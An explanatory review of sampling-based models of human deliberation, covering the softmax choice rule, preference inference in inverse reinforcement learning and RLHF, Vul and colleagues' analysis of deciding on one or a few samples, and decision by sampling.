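# Sampling-based models of human deliberation and the variability of human choice

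## Why people's choices vary, and the usual way to model it

Sampling-based models of deliberation are theories of why a person who faces the same choice twice may decide differently. For example, a woman might choose a new restaurant one Friday and a familiar one the next, though neither restaurant has changed and she has learned nothing new. According to these theories, she considered only the few possibilities that came to mind each time and chose the restaurant that looked better on those, and different possibilities came to mind on the second Friday. Most researchers who infer preferences from choices instead assume that she has a settled value for each restaurant, and they treat any departure from the one she values more as random error.

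Such switches are common even when the options are clear and money is at stake. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) analysed the choices of 155 people who saw the same 47 pairs of gambles four times each, with the payoffs and probabilities shown as numbers. People made the same choice on any two showings of a pair 80.7% of the time, so they reversed about one time in five. Their choices were more consistent when the gambles differed more in average payoff. According to a literature review cited by Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *Noise in Cognition*, people reverse about 25% of their choices when the average payoffs are close.

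Anyone who infers preferences from choices has to decide what it means when a person reverses an earlier choice. This matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbot answers that draw on users' personal details, ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They favoured the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 34 of 46 (74%) when they had first called one answer much better, but 17 of 29 (59%), not far from chance, when they had called it slightly better. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, report a more extreme case, in which an annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They were looking for large discrepancies,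 so this case doesn't show how often ratings vary that much.

A learner that receives 10, 50 and 100 from the same annotator can sensibly average them if the annotator has a fixed opinion and reports it with error, but averaging makes much less sense if the annotator never had an opinion to report. In a middle case, the annotator cares about several things, and a different one mattered most each time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a real, if weak, preference, but they object that the usual models cannot distinguish this person from one who has no preference at all.

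### Expected utility and the softmax rule

The usual approach starts from a standard of good choice. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose the new restaurant is worth 5 on a good night and 0 on a bad one, while the familiar restaurant is always worth 2. The diner has read some reviews and heard a friend's report. The probabilities she should hold after taking such evidence into account are her posterior, and here the posterior gives a good night a probability of 0.6. The new restaurant then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3. Brockbank, Holdaway and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling Data, Beliefs, and Actions*, write the general form as

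EU(a) = Σ U(a; s) P(s | x),

where a is the action, x is the evidence, and the sum runs over the possible states of the world s. Someone who maximised expected utility without fail would go to the new restaurant every Friday.

Since people do not behave like that, modellers add noise, and they nearly always add it with the softmax rule, also called Boltzmann or logit choice. The rule makes an option's chance of being chosen proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant:

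P(a) = exp(β v(a)) / Σ exp(β v(b)).

Here v(a) is the value of option a, usually its expected utility, and the denominator sums over all available options. With β = 1, the new restaurant gets a weight of exp(3) ≈ 20.1 and the familiar one exp(2) ≈ 7.4, so the diner picks the new one with probability 20.1/27.5, or about 73%.

The constant β, called the inverse temperature, sets how reliably the diner picks the better restaurant. At β = 0 she chooses at random. With the same one-point gap between the restaurants, she picks the better one 62% of the time at β = 0.5 and 95% of the time at β = 3, and this probability approaches 100% as β increases. For two options the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−β(v(a) − v(b)))), which depends only on β and the gap between the two values. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we can infer only the product of β and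 the gap from choices alone. RLHF reward models, which learn to score answers from people's comparisons, commonly use this two-option formula with β set to 1.

The softmax rule has a long history in mathematical psychology. Under Luce's choice axiom, an option's chance of being chosen is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. As Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) explain in *LESS is More*, the softmax rule follows if desirability is the exponential of reward. According to *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Ortega and Braun showed that the rule is also the best policy for an agent that starts out indifferent between actions and has limited energy for finding out which ones are rewarding.

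### From choices back to preferences

A choice rule predicts behaviour from a person's values. To infer values from behaviour instead, an observer needs an observation model, which is an assumption about how a person's goals or rewards produce the behaviour the observer sees. Skalse and Abate (2024) call this a behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behaviour, and the softmax rule is one of its standard observation models.

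Bayes' rule does the reversing. If R is a hypothesis about what the person values, then

P(R | choice) ∝ P(choice | R) P(R).

The observer multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed choice under that hypothesis, which the softmax rule gives. The observer then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that the diner values the new restaurant one point more than the familiar one, one point less, or the same. The observer assumes β = 1 and sees her choose each restaurant once. This pair of choices has probability 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 0.20 if she values the restaurants unequally and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if she values them equally. The observer now assigns 39% to "the same" and 31% to each of the other possibilities. An observer who assumed β = 3 would assign 73% to "the same", because a reliable chooser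 would rarely pick a restaurant she valued a full point less. Under the softmax rule, a reversal is therefore evidence that the person is close to indifferent, and the observer's assumed β determines how strong that evidence is.

Goal inference follows the same steps, with destinations in place of values. An observer watches someone's first few moves and estimates how probable those moves would be if the person were heading for each of several places. Bobu and colleagues want robots to do this, so that a robot working beside someone can infer the person's goal and help.

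All of this depends on the observation model being roughly right. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A researcher using a model that treats deviations from the person's values as unstructured noise may predict the next cigarette very well and still conclude that the person wants to smoke. Skalse and Abate argue that the true link between preferences and behaviour is so complicated that any simple observation model will be misspecified, meaning that it will not match the process that produced the behaviour. The important question is therefore how much a given mismatch distorts the inferred preferences.

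### Two assumptions inside the softmax rule

Under the softmax rule, the only thing about an option that affects its probability of being chosen is its value. A certain 3 and a gamble that averages 3 are therefore interchangeable. The ratio of two options' probabilities is exp(β(v(a) − v(b))), regardless of what other options are available. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) proves that with at least three options, only the exponential form makes this ratio depend solely on the difference in value while making better options likelier. (The ratio for a and b times the ratio for b and c must equal the ratio for a and c, and only exponentials turn sums of differences into products in this way.) Pitis offers this as guidance for designing artificial agents, not as a description of people, and notes that the requirement breaks down when options are similar or redundant.

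Bobu and colleagues tested this breakdown of the softmax rule in an online task where participants chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When participants had one good path on the left and an equally long one on the right, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same two paths plus two close variants of the right-hand one. The softmax rule treats each variant as a full competitor, so it predicts that 23% would go left, but 41% did. Only 37 people took part in the second condition, but the difference from the softmax prediction was statistically significant. People seem to have treated the three right-hand paths more like a single option.

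Further evidence comes from choices between gambles. Sanborn and colleagues describe a pair in which one gamble gives a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10, and the other gives a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. The first has a higher average value, £5.50 against £4.50, and it also dominates the second, meaning that it offers at least as good a chance of winning any given sum or more. In two studies of dominated pairs, people were inconsistent only 2.39% and 5.48% of the time. If choices depended only on average value, a pair like this should produce as many errors as any other pair whose averages differ by £1. The comparison with the 25% reversal rate is loose because that figure comes from gambles with closer averages, but Sanborn and colleagues take the two findings together as a sign that noise in the response cannot fully explain why choices vary.

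The other assumption is that errors on separate choices are independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate it with a commuter who has three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, and the observer knows that the commuter wants a short trip. For four days the commuter takes route A. Most people would then predict route A for day five, but an observer who uses the softmax rule still predicts route B with the same confidence as on day one, because under that rule past choices carry no information about the next once the rewards are known.

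The problem is worse if the observer is unsure of the rewards. Suppose the rule gives route A a 10% chance on any one day. If the errors are independent, the chance of the commuter taking it four days in a row is 1 in 10,000. The observer will look for a more likely explanation and infer that the commuter likes route A. A habit, or a single mistaken belief about traffic, is then treated as four independent pieces of evidence for a preference. There is also direct evidence that human noise carries over from one trial to the next. Sanborn and colleagues report that when people repeatedly try to tap out the same three-second interval, their errors stay correlated over long stretches. Most of that evidence concerns numerical estimates, however, and much less concerns choices between two options.

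### Variability that comes from deliberating

The softmax formula gives the probability of each choice but doesn't describe how the person arrives at it. In preference learning, modellers usually apply it to the correct expected utilities, which in effect assumes that the person evaluates every option correctly and then selects a response with some randomness. Variability that enters at this selection stage is called response noise. Konovalova and Pachur observe in *Taking Probabilistic Choice Seriously* that researchers have long treated the randomness of choice as a residual term of this sort, without principled assumptions about where it comes from.

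The alternative is that the evaluation itself varies. A sample is one possible outcome, state of the world, hypothesis or remembered value that a person calls to mind while deciding, and a sample-based agent is a model of a person who picks whichever option looks best on the k samples drawn. Suppose the diner draws one sample (k = 1) by picturing one evening at the new restaurant. With probability 0.6 she pictures a good night worth 5, which beats the familiar restaurant's 2, so she goes to the new one. With probability 0.4 she pictures a bad night and goes to the familiar one. She therefore has a 48% chance of choosing differently on any two Fridays, even though she never slips, her tastes are stable, and she is not close to indifferent, since the restaurants are a full point apart. Variability that arises because different samples come up on different occasions is called sampling noise.

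Sanborn and colleagues argue that much of the noise in human choice arises during mental computation, because people still reverse their choices when gambles are written in numerals, which leave little room for errors of perception. This noise could come from sampling, but Sanborn and colleagues list two rival explanations: people might make random slips in mental arithmetic, or switch between rules of thumb from one trial to the next. They favour sampling because it could explain the pattern of the noise as well as its presence.

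Theories of this kind also differ over what people sample. The diner sampled possible outcomes of an evening. Konovalova and Pachur describe an account of impatience based on the same idea, in which people judge a future reward by simulating it noisily and relying on their prior expectations when the simulation is vague.

In other theories, people sample hypotheses about how the world is. Brockbank and colleagues give the example of someone dressing for a party without knowing what kind it will be. The person considers two or three kinds, which come to mind about in proportion to their probability, and ignores the rest. Answers to a simple factual question can also show this kind of sampling. When people guessed twice what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, their guesses were less correlated if the second came three weeks later than if it came immediately. Brockbank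 and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people reuse a sample while they still remember it and draw a new one later.

A third possibility is that people judge a value by comparing it with a sample of remembered values. In an example from Spicer and colleagues, a reward of £50 looks large to someone whose recent rewards ranged from £10 to £20, and small to someone used to more than £100. If a person recalls only a few past rewards, how good £50 seems at that moment depends on which ones they recall.

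Finally, people may sample plans. Someone dressing for a party chooses the best of a handful of outfits that come to mind, without reviewing every combination of clothes in the wardrobe. If plans are sampled this way, the best possible outfit has no chance of being chosen on an evening when it doesn't come to mind, so an observer who sees the person leave in something else learns very little about how much they like the best one. The softmax rule cannot reproduce this, because it gives every available option some chance of being chosen and a very good one a high chance.

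## Deciding after simulating one or a few possibilities

The diner who pictures a single evening before choosing a restaurant picks the option with the lower expected utility 40% of the time. Picturing three evenings and averaging them would reduce this only to 35%, and picturing five would reduce it to 32%. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argue that such gains are often not worth the time they take, so someone who decides after one or a few samples may be using her time well. Their argument was motivated by several experiments in which people's answers were about right on average, though each person seemed to have considered very little.

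### People who seem to hold one hypothesis

Category learning provides the clearest case. Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley had people study nine objects, five labelled A and four labelled B, and then sort seven new ones. Each object had four binary features, and no single feature separated the As from the Bs, so people had to use either a simple rule with exceptions or a complicated rule without exceptions.

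*A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) models an ideal learner facing this problem. The learner considers every rule that combines features with "and" and "or". Shorter rules start out more probable, and each example that a rule gets wrong reduces its probability by a constant factor. For these nine objects, the most probable rules are "the first feature is 0" and "the third feature is 0", with a posterior probability of about 23% each, and many other rules share the rest. The learner classifies each object by averaging the predictions of all the rules, weighted by their probabilities. These predictions closely match the proportion of people who called each object an A (R² = 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

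The averages would look the same whether each person weighed all the rules or held only one, drawn at random according to the posterior, and applied it to everything. Looking at each person's whole set of answers can tell the two apart. The two leading rules disagree about four of the seven new objects, and between 40% and 56% of people put each of those four in category A. If people answered each question separately at these rates, every mixture of answers would be common, whereas if each person held one rule, most people's answers would follow some rule consistently.

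People's answers were much closer to the one-rule pattern. Goodman and colleagues compared both accounts with the frequencies of 36 sets of answers. A model that treats each answer as a separate draw explained at best 24% of the variation, even though it reproduced the group average for every question. A model in which each person holds a single rule and slips on 9% of answers explained 85%. The slips are response noise, but most of the variation in this model comes from people having different rules.

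In a second experiment, 47 students saw a few examples of an invented species of amoeba and then classified 128 amoebas, which varied in seven features. One participant's answers matched a one-feature rule on 97% of trials. That rule misclassified one of the five examples the participant had studied, although an equally simple rule fitted all five. An ideal learner who picked the most probable rule would not have chosen the participant's rule, but someone who drew a rule at random from the posterior easily might have.

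The other case concerns guesses about everyday quantities. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, put questions such as this one to 350 undergraduates: a cake has been in the oven for 35 minutes, so how long will it bake in total? They computed ideal answers from real data, including 619 cake recipes. If t is the time so far, Bayes' rule gives

P(total | t) ∝ P(total) / total, for totals of at least t.

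The first factor is how common each total is. It is divided by the total because someone who walks in at a random moment is less likely to catch a long bake at exactly 35 minutes than a short one. The ideal answer is the median of this posterior. For films that have taken $40 million so far, the median is a final gross of about $60 million. The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the ideal for life spans, film lengths, film grosses, poem lengths and terms in Congress. They were also close for cakes, whose baking times don't follow a simple curve, but were somewhat too high for the reigns of pharaohs.

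Those are medians across many people. Vul and colleagues examined the full spread of the answers and found that it was about as wide as the posterior. Where the posterior gave a 10% chance of a total above some figure, roughly 10% of people guessed above that figure. (Guesses about life spans were more tightly bunched.) The wide spread is what we would expect if each person had called one plausible total to mind and reported it. If everyone had worked out the ideal answer and reported it with a little error, the answers would have bunched around it. Each student answered a given question only once, so these data show that people differ from one another, but not whether the same student would answer differently the next day.

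### How good is a choice made on k samples?

Suppose a driver can reach the airport by a bridge or a tunnel and only one of them will be fast today. Given everything she knows, one route has probability p of being the fast one, where p is at least 0.5. An ideal agent would choose that route and be right with probability p. A sample-based agent instead imagines k possible states of the traffic, drawn from the posterior, and takes the route that is faster in most of them. The probability that the majority favours the likelier route is

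q = Σ C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k − j), summing over all j greater than k/2,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples out of k. The driver picks the likelier route with probability q and is then right with probability p. Otherwise she picks the other one and is right with probability 1 − p. Her overall accuracy is therefore

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

With p = 0.7 and one sample, q is 0.7 and her accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. With three samples q rises to 0.784 and accuracy to 0.61, and with five they are 0.837 and 0.63. The ideal agent scores 0.70 and someone who tosses a coin scores 0.50. (Only odd numbers matter here. A second sample can only agree with the first or produce a tie, so it never helps.)

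These gains are small because choosing is easier than estimating. Jakob Bernoulli calculated that it would take more than 25,000 observations to be practically certain of the probability of an event with two possible outcomes to within one part in fifty. The driver only needs to know which route is more likely to be fast, not whether p is 0.70 or 0.72, and even one sample is enough to do better than chance.

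How much accuracy the driver loses by stopping early depends on p. When p is close to 0.5, it hardly matters which route she picks, and when p is close to 1, the first sample almost always gives the right answer. A one-sample agent loses the most at p = 0.75, where she is right 62.5% of the time instead of 75%. Since the driver can't know p before she starts thinking, Vul and colleagues average over all values of p, treating them as equally likely. On that assumption, accuracy is 50% with no samples, 67% with one, 70% with three, 71% with five and 75% for the ideal agent, so the first sample provides two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing.

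### What the time costs

Vul and colleagues then suppose that samples take time and that the agent always has another decision to make. They define the action/sample ratio as the time needed to carry out a choice divided by the time needed to draw one sample. If acting takes ten seconds and imagining one state of the traffic takes one second, the ratio is 10. The agent wants to earn as much as possible per unit of time, so she cares about both her accuracy and the number of decisions she makes.

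At a ratio of 1 she shouldn't think at all, provided that mistakes cost nothing. In 100 seconds she could make 100 one-second guesses and get about 50 right. If she drew one sample each time, she would make only 50 decisions, so she could at best equal that score by never being wrong. At a ratio of 10, some thinking pays. Direct calculation from the model gives these results for someone with 1,000 seconds, ten-second actions and one-second samples:

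| Samples per decision | Accuracy if p = 0.7 | Accuracy averaged over p | Correct answers in 1,000 seconds | Correct minus wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 58% | 67% | 61 | 30 |
| 3 | 61% | 70% | 54 | 31 |
| 5 | 63% | 71% | 48 | 29 |

The last two columns average over p. If a correct answer earns a point and a wrong one loses nothing, drawing one sample is clearly best, and drawing five is worse than guessing. If a wrong answer loses a point, one and three samples are almost tied.

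Vul and colleagues report the ratios of action time to sample time at which the best number of samples changes under each payoff scheme. When mistakes carry no penalty, they say a first sample becomes worthwhile at a ratio of 2, but this appears to be wrong. Guessing earns an average of 1/2 point per action. Taking one sample raises this to 2/3 but makes each decision take 1 + 1/c times as long, where c is the ratio. The two strategies break even when 1 + 1/c = (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3, so c = 3. At a ratio of 2, an agent who takes one sample earns only 0.44 points in the time a guesser earns 0.50. The correction slightly widens the range in which guessing is best, so it doesn't weaken their argument. One sample then remains the best number until the ratio reaches 39.

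When a wrong answer loses as much as a correct one gains, guessing gains nothing on average, so one sample is always better than none. Vul and colleagues report that one sample is best when acting takes less than 10 times as long as drawing a sample. The exact threshold is a ratio of 9, above which three samples do better. Five samples become best at a ratio of 25 and seven at 49, so the best number grows roughly with the square root of the ratio. At a ratio of 100, the agent should draw nine samples.

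Whether people should decide on one sample therefore depends on how quickly they can think of possibilities. Vul and colleagues speculate that the ratio of trial time to time per sample is near 10 in laboratory tasks, since most trials last a few seconds and considering a hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds. A ratio of 10 is close to the point where three samples become better than one if mistakes are penalized, so it supports "one or a few" better than "one".

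### Several options, continuous answers and flexible stopping

With more than two options, a one-sample choice falls further short of the ideal. Suppose exactly one of 32 options is right and all ways of dividing the probability among them are equally likely. A blind guess is then right 3% of the time, a one-sample choice 6% and an ideal choice 13%. The first sample provides less than a third of the possible gain, compared with two-thirds for two options. It still nearly doubles the agent's chance of being right, so without penalties it is worth taking once the ratio exceeds about 1.07.

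Vul and colleagues simulated choices among 4, 8, 16 and 32 options and found that taking one sample is best over a wide range of times per sample. As each sample takes less time, the best number of samples rises faster when there are more options, and it reached 75 in the range they tested. If the time per sample is fixed, the best number of samples grows with the logarithm of the number of options, while accuracy falls. People behave similarly when nobody controls their speed or accuracy. As the number of options increases, they make more mistakes and their response times grow with its logarithm, a regularity called the Hick–Hyman law.

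In all these cases, one imagined state of the world tells us about every option at once, because it determines which of them would be right. But a thought often tells us about only one option, as when a student samples a course to find out whether the subject is any good. *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma* (Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2020) shows how best to divide a fixed number of samples among many options of unknown quality when the division must be chosen in advance. With about four samples, it is best to try four options once each, and with ten, to try five options twice each. When there are many samples, the number of options worth examining grows only with the square root of the number of samples, so someone with 100 samples should look at about ten options. Here too, the best policy leaves most possibilities unexamined, even though there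 is no penalty for taking time.

Some answers lie on a scale, such as how long to wait for a late friend. Vul and colleagues assume that the posterior is a bell curve and that the reward for an answer also follows a bell curve, centered on the truth. The agent averages her samples. If the two curves are equally wide, an answer based on one sample earns 58% of the maximum reward on average, and the best possible answer earns 71%. If the reward curve is much wider than the posterior, almost any reasonable answer does well, and if it is much narrower, even the best answer will probably miss. Extra samples help little in either case. Between these extremes, the agent should draw many samples if each takes little time, up to about 70 in the range Vul and colleagues tested, but one is enough whenever ten or fewer samples would double the time per decision.

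An agent who plans to draw five samples and finds that the first three favour the same option has no reason to draw the other two. Vul and colleagues therefore tried two policies that don't fix k in advance. Under one, the agent stops when an option leads by a set number of samples, which also produces choice probabilities closely related to the softmax rule. Under the other, she stops when a set number of samples favour one option. The agent earns slightly more under either policy than with a fixed k when samples take little time, but the average number of samples hardly changes. Without penalties, it is still zero or one at ratios below 25.

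### Probability matching and the effect of stakes

Sampling could also explain probability matching, a long-standing puzzle in which people and animals choose each option as often as it is likely to be right, instead of always choosing the likeliest. Suppose the left lever pays out on 70% of trials and the right lever on the other 30%. Someone who has learned this should always choose left and would then be right 70% of the time. In many experiments, people instead choose left about 70% of the time, which makes them right on only 58% of trials. A person who recalls one random past trial and picks the lever that paid out on it would behave this way. If she recalled more trials, she would choose left more often.

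Probability matching by itself is weak evidence for sampling, because it has other explanations. Green, Benson, Kersten and Schrater propose that people match because they are unsure how the rewards come about, and that matching is a sensible response to that uncertainty. In a footnote to the doctoral thesis *Sampling in Human Cognition* (2010), which contains an earlier version of the argument, Vul considers this account preferable for the lever experiments, since it also predicts how people's switching between levers changes over time. But Vul thinks sampling has the advantage of also applying to choices people make by reasoning, where they have no run of past trials to learn from.

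The time-cost model predicts that people should draw more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this prediction on 25 probability-matching studies from a review by Vulkan. For each study, they computed how much more a participant would earn per trial, in US cents, by always choosing the better option instead of matching. With the levers above and a payment of one cent for each correct answer, the difference is 0.70 − 0.58 = 0.12 cents.

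Vul and colleagues then estimated an effective number of samples for each study from how far people's choices departed from matching. The odds that the left lever pays are 7 to 3, and a person who matches chooses it at the same odds, or 70% of the time. Someone who chooses it at the square of those odds, 49 to 9, picks it 84% of the time. That frequency corresponds to about 3.4 samples, because an agent who keeps drawing samples until one lever is two ahead also picks the left lever 84% of the time and draws that many on average.

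Studies with higher stakes had larger effective sample sizes. The correlation between the logarithms of stakes and effective sample size was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). Vul and colleagues interpret this as people thinking more when more is at stake. They cite an experiment by Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy in which people came closer to always choosing the better option as they received more training and reward.

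The correlation is only indirect evidence that people take more samples when the stakes are higher, because nobody observed the samples. The effective sample size is calculated from how often people chose the better option, so it would also rise if people evaluated the levers perfectly and slipped less often in acting on their choice when more money was involved. A softmax model with a higher inverse temperature at higher stakes fits the result just as well. The 25 studies also came from different laboratories and differed in much besides the stakes. Both quantities in the correlation depend on p, the probability that the better option pays, which varied between studies, so part of the correlation could come from the way they were calculated. An experiment that assigned the same people to different stakes at random and kept p fixed would avoid these last two problems, but it still couldn't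 distinguish taking more samples from slipping less often.

### Does deciding on two samples count as Bayesian?

The study of everyday predictions attracted a lot of attention because it seemed to show that ordinary people carry accurate probability distributions in their heads. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, a critique that reused the study's title, showed that much less knowledge would produce the same results. In their model, a person asked to predict the total baking time of a cake that has been in the oven for 35 minutes recalls how long two other cakes took. She discards any time under 35 minutes and reports the shortest that remains. If neither remains, she adds 30% to the current time. She would say 50 minutes if she recalled cakes that took 30 and 50, and 45 minutes if she recalled cakes that took 45 and 60.

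Mozer and colleagues simulated as many such people as had answered the original questions. The simulated medians fit the human medians better than the Bayesian model did in six of the eight domains. The largest error was on the life span of a 96-year-old. The simulated people rarely recalled anyone older, so they fell back on adding 30% and predicted an age of about 125. Reducing the 30% to 3% for that domain removed the problem. The simulated answers varied no more than the real ones, so the model could not be rejected for overstating how much people's answers vary.

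Mozer and colleagues concluded that the accuracy came from combining many people's answers. The median answer can be very accurate even when each person knows little. In 1906, for example, visitors to a country fair were collectively almost exactly right about the weight of an ox. Because two samples per person were enough to match the data, Mozer and colleagues considered the sampling account "qualitatively distinct" from Bayesian inference. They would have regarded the two accounts as much the same if matching the data had taken 20 samples per person.

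Vul and colleagues reply that the number of samples is a poor test. Statisticians recommend hundreds or thousands of samples to describe a whole distribution accurately, but a person who only has to act needs far fewer. Even a single sample from the posterior reflects both prior knowledge and the evidence at hand. On this view, the mind makes one or a few demanding Bayesian computations, then stops because of the time more would take.

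This reply works well for the agent that Vul and colleagues describe, who gets closer to the ideal as she draws more samples, but less well for the two-cake model. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is accurate only when k is small. Someone who recalled a thousand cakes and reported the shortest baking time over 35 minutes would say 36, however long most cakes take. Recalling more cakes would make her predictions worse, so it is hard to see her as doing a shortened version of Bayesian inference. Researchers could in principle distinguish the two accounts by getting people to recall more examples and checking whether their predictions improve.

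The accounts can also differ about what the person knows. She may have an accurate idea of baking times and call a couple of them to mind, or she may have only ever known two cakes. A crowd of such people would give the same spread of answers in either case. But if we asked her again next month, she might give a different answer in the first case and should give the same one in the second. So only in the first case would sampling add noise to one person's repeated choices.

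Vul and colleagues faced this ambiguity when they asked people several times to guess the price of items such as a diamond ring. One person's guesses varied much less than real prices do, while different people's average guesses varied about as much as real prices. People may have reused a price they had already thought of, or each may have had a fixed and mistaken idea of what rings cost. Vul and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which from the price data. They favour reuse because of other experiments, including the one in which repeated guesses about the world's airports were less alike after three weeks. In another, people with smaller working memories gave less similar guesses even when they made the second immediately after the first, as we would expect if they had already forgotten the first sample.

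Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, tried to find out what a single person knows by basing later questions on that person's earlier answers. Someone who remembers the baking times of only two cakes should soon get stuck on those times, whereas someone who knows more about baking times should keep giving answers across the range. Vul and colleagues cite this work to support the view that people's predictions are samples from the posterior.

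### What the optimality result assumes

The calculations show that taking one or a few samples can be best for a particular kind of agent. They may not justify a real person in stopping so early, because real people resemble that agent only loosely in some respects.

The model assumes that each sample is an independent draw from the exact posterior. But the algorithms statisticians use for hard problems may need many steps to reach one usable sample, and successive samples tend to resemble each other. Vul and colleagues acknowledge that producing a single exact sample may involve a good deal of deduction. A slow sample lowers the action/sample ratio, which favours drawing few. But "one sample" can then stand for a long stretch of careful thought, so a small k doesn't imply that the person decided hastily. If she stops before the process has finished, her sample will come from some other distribution,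 and the accuracy figures will no longer apply.

The model also treats time as the only drawback of thinking. Vul and colleagues point out that adding effort or fatigue would favour even fewer samples. However, the assumption that all values of p are equally likely itself favours small samples, because it includes many easy problems where the first sample is nearly always right. Someone who faces only 70:30 problems, loses a point for each mistake and has a ratio of 10 would do best with five samples. Vul and colleagues acknowledge that problems of about this difficulty call for more samples, but expect much larger numbers to be optimal only in very constrained conditions.

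The assumption that decisions repeat matters more. The agent hurries because another decision is waiting that is worth as much as the current one. That describes a laboratory task with hundreds of trials, but not someone choosing a house. If no other decision is waiting, the agent only has to judge whether another sample is worth the time and effort. Going from one sample to three raises accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on average. If the right answer is worth $10 more than the wrong one, the two extra samples are worth 33 cents, which may not justify the effort. If it is worth $10,000 more, they are worth $333, and few people value a minute's thought so highly. Vul and colleagues agree that people should think harder when the stakes are higher, so this objection limits their slogan more than their theory.

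When one sample can inform many decisions, the agent should be willing to draw more samples, because the time each one takes is spread over all those decisions. The students who classified amoebas used what they had learned 128 times in a row, so under the model they should have drawn more samples than people making a single choice. Yet many seem to have relied on one simple rule. A second rule may have been hard to find, or the students may have had little reason to care, since nobody told them whether they were right. Either way, the best evidence that people use very few samples comes from a setting where the time needed to draw more is a comparatively weak explanation.

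Vul and colleagues apply this argument only to choices and guesses that depend on what a person thinks is probably true. When people rate how similar two things are, or how likely a cause is to produce its effect, they seem to take many possibilities into account. People also often come close to ideal performance in simple perceptual and motor tasks.

Finally, in the two-option model, all correct answers are equally good and all mistakes are equally bad. Vul and colleagues use Russian roulette to show what can go wrong when some mistakes are much worse than others. One of six chambers holds a bullet, so a player who imagines one spin misses the fatal outcome five times out of six. With three samples she still misses it 58% of the time, and with ten, 16%. If she relies only on her samples, she will sometimes judge the game safe and pull the trigger. Vul and colleagues suggest that people might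 protect themselves by sampling extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants. That would make the bullet easier to notice, but it could also lead people to overestimate how common such disasters are.

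## Decision by sampling: judging a value by its rank among remembered values

So far, the diner has imagined different evenings but always known what each was worth to her. Stewart, Chater and Brown dropped that assumption in their 2006 theory of decision by sampling. In this theory, people have no inner scale on which a meal or a sum of money has a fixed worth. They judge how good something is by its rank among a few similar things that come to mind. Because they sample these comparison values rather than the consequences of their actions, their judgments can vary even when they know exactly what they will get.

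### From comparisons to a value

Stewart (2009), in *Decision by Sampling*, explains the procedure with a gain of £12. The person has a small set of other amounts in mind, some from the options in front of her and some from past experience. Suppose they are £1, £5, £33, £45 and £82. She compares £12 with each of them and asks only which is larger. It beats £1 and £5 and loses to the other three, so its subjective value is 2/5. In general, if Y is a set of k comparison values, the subjective value of x is

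s(x, Y) = (number of values in Y that x beats) / k.

The margin by which a value wins or loses a comparison makes no difference, so the £12 would still be worth 2/5 if the largest amount in mind were £82,000. Stewart built the theory on yes-or-no comparisons because people are good at telling which of two things is larger and bad at estimating how large either one is. The same procedure applies to probabilities, delays, fuel efficiency and anything else that comes in amounts. For losses and delays, the smaller value wins.

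The same sum can therefore look good to one person and poor to another with the same tastes and bank balance, depending on which other sums they have in mind. Stewart, Reimers and Harris (2015), in *On the Origin of Utility, Weighting, and Discounting Functions*, give the example of $10. For someone thinking of $2, $5, $8 and $15, $10 is larger than three of the four sums and has a value of 0.75. For someone thinking of $2, $15, $19 and $25, it is larger than only one and has a value of 0.25.

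### The average value and the spread around it

One person's judgment can also vary from day to day. Suppose $10 beats 60% of all the amounts a person might recall, and she recalls five of them at random. Each comparison is like tossing a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, so the number of wins follows a binomial distribution. If F is the proportion of remembered amounts that are smaller than $10, its judged value has

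mean = F and variance = F(1 − F) / k.

Here the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. The $10 wins at most two comparisons 32% of the time and looks mediocre, and it wins at least four 34% of the time and looks excellent. The standard deviation would fall to 0.11 with 20 comparisons and to 0.05 with 100.

The mean valuation depends only on what is in memory, while the spread also depends on k, the number of amounts recalled. Someone who compared $10 with every amount she could remember would value it at exactly 0.6 every time, which is also the average for someone who recalls five amounts. Most research on decision by sampling concerns average valuations. Evidence that these follow rank therefore doesn't show that people use small samples, or even that they sample at all.

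How much this spread affects choices depends on whether the person judges both options against the same sample. If she compares $10 and $8 with the same five amounts, $8 can never win more comparisons than $10. But if she recalls five new amounts for each option, and $8 exceeds half the amounts in her memory, $8 wins more comparisons 26% of the time. Hardly anyone would choose $8 over $10, so people facing such a choice must either use a shared sample or compare the two sums directly. Sampling noise should matter more when neither option is better in every way, for example when one offers more money and the other a better chance of winning it.

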